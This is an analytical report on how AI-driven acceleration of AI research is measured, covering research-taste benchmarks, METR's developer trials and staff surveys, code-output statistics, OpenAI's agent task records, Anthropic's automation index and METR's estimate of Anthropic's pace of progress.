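For a human baseline, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who work on language models and gave them 45 of the harder pairs. Five people judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best expert on each topic would have got 27 right, though choosing the experts by their results on the same pairs inflates their score. With so few pairs, the model's lead over the best experts could easily be due to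 chance.

The experts also hardly agreed with one another. Each sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to make the majority. If quick human judgements of ideas are this unreliable, they aren't hard to beat.

Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 35 ideas, some generated by AI, whose results had never been public. Its accuracy was well below 77%, but it still got 63.6% right without being able to rely on memory of the results.

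The gain from training is important for early warning because tests of released models can miss it. In June 2025, someone testing only those models would have concluded that they had almost no ability to predict which ideas work. A few thousand examples were enough to give GPT-4.1 that ability, and a company with better data could have done the same without announcing it. Still, choosing between two ideas is a small part of taste, since somebody had already thought of both and decided how to compare them.

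### Designing experiments and learning from them

In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, the model under test has to think of the experiments itself. It acts as the Researcher, describing experiments in words and interpreting the results. A second agent, the Coder, is always Claude Opus 4.8. It writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code, so a model can't score better just by being a better programmer.

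The eight tasks are new, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep their details secret to prevent contamination, but they published one task that they decided not to use. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, including Zulu and Basque, which have little text. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection. The goal is for that model to predict text in all nine languages as well as possible. This leaves many choices open, such as how to recognise a bad web page and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text.

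Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least two attempted each task. The experts worked with the same Coder and budget, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If the baseline took 40 hours to reach its final score and a model reached that score in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

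Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 had 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, though the intervals for both include 1. GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3 months. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them.

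They also compared final results regardless of how long they took. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. Scores on this scale have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because late improvements take the most computing time. Suppose an expert spends 40 hours on a task, getting most of the way in the first 10 and making small gains in the other 30. A model that is slightly better throughout might pass the expert's final score after 17 hours. Its multiplier would be about 2.4, even if its final score was only a little higher than the expert's.

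Forecasters will see a dramatic acceleration if they look only at the multiplier, and none if they look only at final results. The multiplier is the better guide if a company mainly needs to get known kinds of improvement with fewer resources, but final results are probably better if it needs to achieve something nobody has yet.

In the best human attempts, the experts also first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake noise for progress.

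Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality. They had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. The experts did much the same, with 20% of their solutions tuning a known recipe, 72% combining known parts, and 8% changing an existing part. Since neither group invented a new component in 40 hours of chip time, TasteVal can't show whether people are better than models at inventing.

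#### Hiding the measure of success

TasteVal normally provides a clear score to aim for. To get closer to a minimal task description, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden test existed but not how it worked, and had no access to the practice data and scores. On these tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06.

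Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, which was often a poor guide to the hidden test. Deciding what to measure is a matter of taste, and Opus 5.0 was better at it here.

Four tasks were too few to make either drop statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts always had the score to guide them. But if models really lose about half their efficiency without a clear score, and the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, then vague goals would set them back by only three or four months. That would be a much smaller obstacle than sceptics of benchmarks with clear scores tend to assume. Confirming this estimate would require more tasks, and experts working under the same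 conditions as the models.

#### Predicting a score in advance

Good researchers can often predict how an experiment will turn out without running it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and had them predict the scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of always predicting no change and the limit set by random variation between runs. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030.

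This is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months, so models have probably also become more efficient in other ways. One is persistence. After 30 of the 40 hours, Fable 5.1 could still find improvements in 43% of its attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

TasteVal came too late to give early warning of the faster progress at Anthropic that METR dates from October 2025. Its trend turned upwards two months later, in December, and Jaffe and Sherburn didn't publish it until October 2026. It could still give early warning of what comes next, because they can test each new model as it appears, and models can score well above humans before reaching the maximum.

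### Agreeing with experts

Some proposals for making future AI systems safer can't be judged by their results, because they concern dangers that don't exist yet. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, therefore measures how often a model prefers the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. This is the main metric, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. The benchmark concentrates on cases where the researchers agree with each other.

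Such cases were hard to find. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The judgements they now felt strongly confident about matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time.

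Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. This only just stands out from chance, since tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually give between 40% and 60% agreement. The other models ranged from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly different from chance. Fable 5 rose to 60% from 48% at its lowest thinking setting, and it was the only model that improved with more thinking both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Newer models weren't necessarily better, as Claude Opus 5, a later model than Fable 5, was within the range of chance.

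Part of the problem was how the models read the task. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Models also changed their estimates, by up to 25 percentage points, when the order of the two proposals was reversed. These faults in judging may be easier to fix than a lack of understanding of research.

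It is also unclear how good the experts' preferences are, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Wen and colleagues' experts couldn't predict outcomes better than chance, although they were judging a different kind of idea. If TASTE's researchers are no better, a model with excellent judgement would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. A low score on TASTE therefore shows that a model can't stand in for these researchers, which is what Baig and colleagues set out to test, but it is weaker evidence that the model would choose bad research.

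### What other researchers did next

TastyBench uses citations to avoid relying on a panel's opinions. It starts with papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, and keeps 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. It ranks these by how quickly each gathered citations over its first 15 months. A model then reads short descriptions of the papers' core ideas, two at a time, and picks the more promising idea in each pair. TastyBench combines these choices into a second ranking and scores the model by how well the two rankings correlate.

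Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly on this test of research taste, whatever the prompt. Longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read the full introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss the results. The paper treats that score as a rough minimum for superhuman taste.

The test had no human baseline, so nobody knows whether an expert would do better from a one-paragraph description. Citations also may not measure merit well. A paper can be cited often because it comes from a famous laboratory or includes convenient code, and a method that companies quietly adopt may be cited rarely. The models probably had one advantage, because the papers were over a year old and the training data may have included later work discussing them. The models still failed, perhaps because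 the descriptions were too vague to identify the papers.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has agents write research proposals and then checks whether researchers later did similar work. The agents could search papers published up to the end of 2025 in four fields, including code generation and automated research. They wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with papers from January to August 2026. The agents averaged 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. Human papers don't resemble each other much either. In machine learning systems, one of the four fields, they scored only 13.6 out of 100 when compared with one another on their ideas.

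Agents often chose the same problems as human researchers but seldom the same concrete approach. Zhong and colleagues also varied how much the agents knew about the field. With the shortest brief, which only named and defined the field, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept proposing similar things. In machine learning systems, its proposals scored 17 out of 100 for diversity, compared with 85 for the human papers. When each agent got a topic and could see what other agents had proposed, diversity rose to 53, but the match with human ideas rose only from 1.4 to 2.3.

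The human papers had an advantage because their authors could react to each other's work and to other news from 2026. A good proposal also counts as a miss if no one happened to pursue the idea. To check for overlooked ideas, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest, so most of these were probably weaker ideas. The AI proposals fell furthest behind the papers in the experts' ratings of how likely they were to succeed.

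IdeaTaste also looks unpromising as a warning signal because newer models don't always score higher. In the field of machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, matched human ideas more closely than did Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which came out six and fifteen months later. All three are small or cheap models, and the largest models might do better. But if scores don't rise as models improve, forecasters can't use them to anticipate acceleration.

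### Choosing the next step in a real project

Anthropic tested research taste using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It then gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

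The judge preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and those of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time. The judge knew that the researcher's step had led nowhere, which might have biased it towards any alternative. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, because the judge rejected about half of Opus 4.5's alternatives. The 13-point rise, measured on 129 moments, is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

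Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone astray, so the figures don't show that Claude had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's step had been a good one, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If the judge always picks a winner, a model that wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win half overall only if the researchers went astray in about two-thirds of their decisions. Anthropic doesn't report how often they do, but experienced people presumably go astray less often than that.

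Claude could still be very useful to those researchers if they had a way to tell when they were about to go wrong and asked it then. Anthropic uses the result mainly to track change over time, and the choice of moments matters less for that. It treats the rise as an early signal that models are getting better at the judgements AI research depends on. A judge from outside the Claude family would make the signal stronger, because the current judge may share preferences with the newer models.

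### Why one model can score so differently

Claude Opus 5.0 scored near chance on TASTE, but its multiplier on TasteVal was 1.29, slightly above that of the best experts. TASTE requires a judgement from a written proposal alone. On TasteVal, an agent sees a result after every experiment, so it can do well despite mediocre first ideas if it learns quickly from failures. Models may be good at learning from results but poor at judging proposals without them.

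The choice of questions also affects whether people or models score higher. Baig and colleagues left out pairs on which nobody had a strong opinion, which raised the human score to 77%. Wen and colleagues didn't filter their 45 pairs for agreement, and their experts did no better than chance. If TASTE had kept all its pairs, the gap between people and models would probably have been far smaller. Anthropic's selection favored the models instead, because it collected the moments at which people did worst.

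The different measures of research taste would give conflicting results even on identical questions. Suppose a model proposes a dull change to the way a company filters its training text, and the change cuts the cost of training by 5%. The proposal is a success if judged by its measured outcome. Experts comparing written proposals might prefer something bolder. The idea would gather no citations if the company kept it secret, and a model acting as judge might reject it unless it was shown the final result.

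Measured outcomes are the best of these yardsticks for forecasting the pace of AI progress, because progress consists of changes that work. But test builders can measure outcomes only for choices that produce results quickly. TasteVal's experiments finish within hours. A decision about which kind of model to build next may take a year to prove right, so test builders usually have to rely on expert opinion to judge choices like that. Strategic taste probably matters more to a company than tactical taste, but these tests measure it least well.

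### Whether taste will remain a barrier

Anthropic accepts that more compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. If so, companies would need a new idea to get further, perhaps a replacement for the transformer. Jaffe and Sherburn add that models have so far improved on TasteVal by tuning known methods and adapting them in moderately difficult ways. Progress may slow when this stops producing gains and only new ideas will help.

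Strategic research also gives models much less feedback to train on than programming does. A laboratory commits to only a few major research directions each year, and when one fails, it often can't tell whether the cause was a bad idea or bad luck.

On the other hand, nobody has publicly tried very hard to train models for taste. Wen and colleagues needed only 6,000 pairs to raise GPT-4.1 from near chance to 77%. AI companies have records of many more experiments, including unpublished failures. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that the improvement they measured may be a by-product of general progress, and it could speed up if companies aimed for it. Anthropic compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which models also failed at before they learned it.

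More thinking may also make up for weaker taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4, though the result is also consistent with no gain. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so a company could afford far more thinking than TasteVal allowed for.

Anthropic's most interesting argument is that progress can compound even if Claude never develops good taste. Setting directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct many more projects, and Anthropic reports that this is already happening.

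The argument holds only up to a point, because Amdahl's law still applies. If setting directions is 5% of the work and people do it no faster than before, no improvement in AI can make the whole job more than 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous gain in labour, and it would arrive well before models had good taste. But each further improvement in AI would add less, so the process would eventually level off unless the directions got better or people learned to set them faster.

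The supply of chips may impose a limit sooner. A researcher who steers ten times as many projects needs chips for ten times as many experiments. Anthropic says that working with capable models has produced far more new ideas and initiatives than it can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and a poor choice takes chip time away from a better idea. As AI makes experiments easier to write, good taste becomes more valuable, and companies have a stronger reason to train their models for it.

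## Trials, staff surveys and task records from real research work

Like Anthropic, Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that AI could greatly speed up research even if it lacks good research taste. Researchers spend much of their time on jobs other than choosing ideas, such as turning instructions into code, launching experiments, checking for bugs and noticing when a training run has gone wrong. If AI takes over these jobs, researchers find out sooner whether their ideas work.

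Companies can also train models for these jobs with existing methods. The results are fairly easy to grade, and people do the work at a keyboard, so a company can record its researchers and train a model to imitate them. Paleka therefore expects companies to work faster by having people and AI work together, well before AI can run a project.

Suppose a researcher spends one day deciding what to try and four days coding, running and checking it. If AI cuts the four days to one, the researcher can test two and a half times as many ideas. The same AI would still fail at the whole project because it can't decide what to try. A poor result on a test of autonomous research, such as the two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, therefore doesn't rule out acceleration. Paleka's title goes too far, because an agent that also failed at the engineering would be little help. Such tests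 do provide some evidence about acceleration if they report the parts of the work separately.

In the best-documented case, Anthropic, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, according to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment of the company. Measuring that kind of help requires observing people at work.

### METR's randomised trials

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Without random assignment, developers would have used AI mostly on the tasks that suited it, which would have biased the comparison.

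METR found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them faster (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

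METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones 4% less, which are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR doesn't trust these numbers, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI probably helps most.

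A trial could understate the speed-up from AI if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so all ten take 74 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of 1.35 times. If the developer holds back those two tasks, the trial covers only the other eight, which take 72 hours instead of 80, a speed-up of 1.11 times.

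The true bias is unknown. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers' expectations were informative, and the missing tasks would probably have raised the average. But 12% is still small, and the missing tasks would have to be very different from the submitted ones for the true speed-up to reach twofold.

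METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that the results were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up and only very weak evidence of its size. Bowley criticised people who were sharing the 18% figure as if METR had established it.

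Each obvious fix to METR's trial design has a drawback. METR could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from holding any back, but the work would be less realistic. It could have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more would refuse to take part. It could also run shorter trials and pay more. If METR had to offer three times the usual rate before developers would give up AI for a week, that might be a rough measure of what AI was worth to them.

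This kind of trial becomes less reliable for early warning as AI becomes more useful. A trial large enough to detect a modest speed-up could have given a warning in 2025. But once AI lets people do several times as much work as they could unaided, hardly anyone will volunteer to work without it in the comparison group.

### Asking the staff

Surveys cost less than trials and don't require anyone to stop using AI. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and, looking back, that it had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed people down. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the trial covered different people and measured time, and a developer can take longer but produce something better. But METR suspects that the survey estimates are too high,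 especially the highest ones.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks they may have had its earlier trial in mind. If so, the answers depend partly on what people have read about other developers' mistaken estimates.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded work they took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the comparison, but it still finds the overall claim plausible.

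METR was more critical of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It thought the results provided little evidence about risk because few people took part, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor.

Even the trend in people's answers could mislead, because they may not always overestimate by the same factor. One Anthropic employee reported not having written code by hand for five months, and someone in that position has to compare today's work with a fading memory of coding by hand. If the error grows as people rely more on AI, the survey will show an acceleration that is partly imaginary.

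#### Estimating the time from transcripts

To avoid self-reports, Amy Deng of METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Deng compared this estimate with the time the person had spent.

The time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR's *Notes* present the method as a way to find an upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because the transcripts cover only work that people chose to do with Claude Code. If someone spends a quarter of the week on such tasks, and AI speeds up those tasks 13-fold but nothing else, the week's output is at most four times what it would have been without AI. The gain also depends on whether the person would have done those tasks without AI.

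### Eight times as much code

Companies can measure how much of their code AI writes without relying on staff opinions. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

The share of code that Claude writes is a weak measure of how much faster engineers work. If Claude writes 80 of the 100 lines an engineer used to write each day, and the engineer spends the saved time checking them, Claude's share is 80% but the engineer produces no more than before. The eightfold rise in code per engineer is more informative. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it.

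If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and up to a fifth of it isn't credited to Claude, that fifth could be as much as 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024. It seems unlikely that they are writing more code by hand than before. Anthropic says that its records miss some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes code generated automatically by other software. This makes 80% a cautious estimate of Claude's share, but it also means that some of the eightfold rise may be code that took little effort to produce.

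Even so, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise in code implies a labour uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and all research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding would only let researchers double their other work, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that an eightfold rise therefore means the extra code is useful in some other way, unless people are producing code they don't need.

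A common model assumes people can partly substitute code for other work, for example by running more experiments and thinking less about each. If the two have equal weight, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then yields √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift depends heavily on his assumptions. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If Claude instead uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the eightfold increase in code is really fourfold, and the uplift is 2. If coding accounted for only a quarter of research to begin with, an eightfold increase gives an uplift of about 1.7. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion. His argument is best taken as a reason to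 doubt that the uplift is close to 1.

### One week measured in three ways

Much of the disagreement between these measures would remain even if everyone reported honestly and counted correctly. Before using AI, a hypothetical researcher spent 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else. With AI, the same coding takes 5 hours, and the researcher spends the 15 hours saved supervising an AI clean-up of old code. The clean-up would have taken 100 hours by hand, but it is worth only as much as 24 hours of the researcher's previous work.

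| What someone measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code, in hours of hand-coding | 120 / 20 | 6 times |
| Time the week's work would have taken without AI | 140 / 40 | 3.5 times |
| Value, in hours of the researcher's previous work | 64 / 40 | 1.6 times |

All three results are correct, but only the last is the labour uplift. The clean-up accounts for most of the difference because nobody would have done it by hand, as with the 800 fixes Claude made at Anthropic.

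The example also shows why the measures can diverge further over time. As AI gets cheaper and better, people use it for jobs that matter less and less. Code output then grows much faster than the value of the work, and a forecaster who extrapolated from code output would expect an acceleration that might not come.

### OpenAI's records of finished tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks that researchers give them, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

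Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Paleka lists monitoring among the jobs that shorten the wait for results, so an agent that does it well could speed up research even if it fails at most other tasks.

These differences also make the trend harder to interpret. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers give them equal numbers of both, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to four-fifths of the tasks, the rate rises to 68% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that researchers had begun to use agents much more for monitoring and technical help. But people also gave agents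 harder tasks as they came to trust them, which would lower the rate, so the net effect could go either way.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Such judgements can overstate success. When METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in a version of SWE-bench, the maintainers would have rejected about half.

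Success without help may be too strict a standard for measuring acceleration, though. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. If a researcher spends 20 minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task, the agent doesn't meet that standard but still saves most of a day.

OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. These figures measure input, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing adds to them as much as one that finds a better training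 method.

The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring output, and it reached a record in August. But OpenAI had also acquired many more chips, so researchers could have run more experiments without any help from AI.

Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding its sessions for helping people fix their experiments. This is among the more convincing evidence because it doesn't rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the questions. It suggests that agents have removed one source of delay, though it doesn't show how much faster research has become.

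### A catalogue of the work

A claim like "AI does 26% of our research" means little without a list of the tasks that make up the research. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 jobs down into tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists is far too vague for this purpose. The first task listed, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything an AI company does.

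Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a more detailed catalogue for AI research alone. It has over 60 tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. Running experiments and systems includes keeping large groups of chips working and catching problems during a training run. Epoch split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, and took particular care with tasks that need research taste.

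Epoch then rated each task on its 0-to-5 automation scale. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at level 4 it leads the work.

With a fixed list of tasks, a company can calculate the percentage at level 4 or above, and outsiders can see what that percentage refers to and which tasks a benchmark covers. OpenAI has already sorted its agents' output by Epoch's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. But a decision about what to work on may take only a few words, so the volume of text is a poor measure of its importance.

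A list of tasks doesn't determine how much each one should count. Suppose AI leads 45 of 60 tasks, or 75%. If people spend 60% of their time on the other 15, AI leads only 40% of the work measured by time. The list also has to change. If AI creates 20 new tasks that only people can do, such as checking the work of thousands of agents, the share of tasks AI leads falls from 75% to 56%, even though AI hasn't become worse at any of them. Epoch acknowledges that new tasks may appear and that AI systems may not need some of the old ones, such as writing memos for colleagues. It also warns that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

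*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time, among other measures. This would help with the weighting and show which tasks were becoming bottlenecks as AI took over the rest.

#### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic got its figure of 26% by applying Epoch's scale to its own work. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

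In August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. It had led less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, instead gives 1% for March, which makes little difference to the trend.

Part of the index's rise from 1% to 26% in half a year could come from where the rating scale sets its cutoffs. Suppose AI did 70% of every task in February and 80% in August, and a rater counted AI as leading once it did 75%. The index would jump from 0 to 100% although AI's contribution had grown by only a seventh. Using Claude to rate Claude is another weakness because a model might overestimate its own contribution, but a consistent error would affect the index's level more than its trend.

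The index's timing is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a warning. METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic to October 2025, and the index was still under 1% four months later. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the index may not have missed much of AI's own effect. But if Paleka is right that AI speeds up research by collaborating and only later comes to lead the work, we should expect this delay.

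The share of work on which AI at least collaborates would then be the better early signal, and Anthropic could reconstruct it for 2025 from old records. This share can't give much warning from now on, because it is already over 90% and can hardly rise further.

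## Measuring the pace of progress inside one company

Anthropic's automation index tracks who leads the work but doesn't measure how fast the company's models are improving. METR tried to estimate that pace from Anthropic's own data, and its assessment of November 5, 2026 is the most detailed public estimate for any AI company so far.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which also includes measurements from pre-training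 and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

The scores of unreleased models were especially useful. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the assessment records the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of their scores. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

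This was still far more access than METR had been given before. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw some private material and was unimpressed by the company's case. Anthropic had even counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and it asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the company's August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

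For the November assessment, METR controlled the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could still tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

### From index scores to a doubled pace

Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

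The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models' scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. dprkay estimates from METR's chart that the recent rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

Unreleased models account for some of this. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, which Anthropic published with one of its Haiku models, was about 1.7, and that adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. The internal models also make it less likely that Claude Mythos Preview was a single leap after which Anthropic's progress returned to its old rate, a possibility that the public models alone left open.

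METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the scale. One of these assumptions is how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Suppose last year's best model could solve all but the hardest tenth of a set of tasks, and this year's can solve half of that tenth. The estimated gain is small if the analyst assumes that the hardest tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, and large if the analyst assumes they are much harder. With different assumptions of this kind, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

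This wider range better shows how much the index can establish on its own. A value of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic's pace of progress has hardly changed since 2025, while 2.9 would mean that it now makes almost three years' progress at its old pace every year.

#### Why other developers' models lower the figure

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One of METR's two explanations for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. If the index underrated Claude models in 2025, for example, part of the later climb would be a correction, and the true acceleration would be closer to 1.4.

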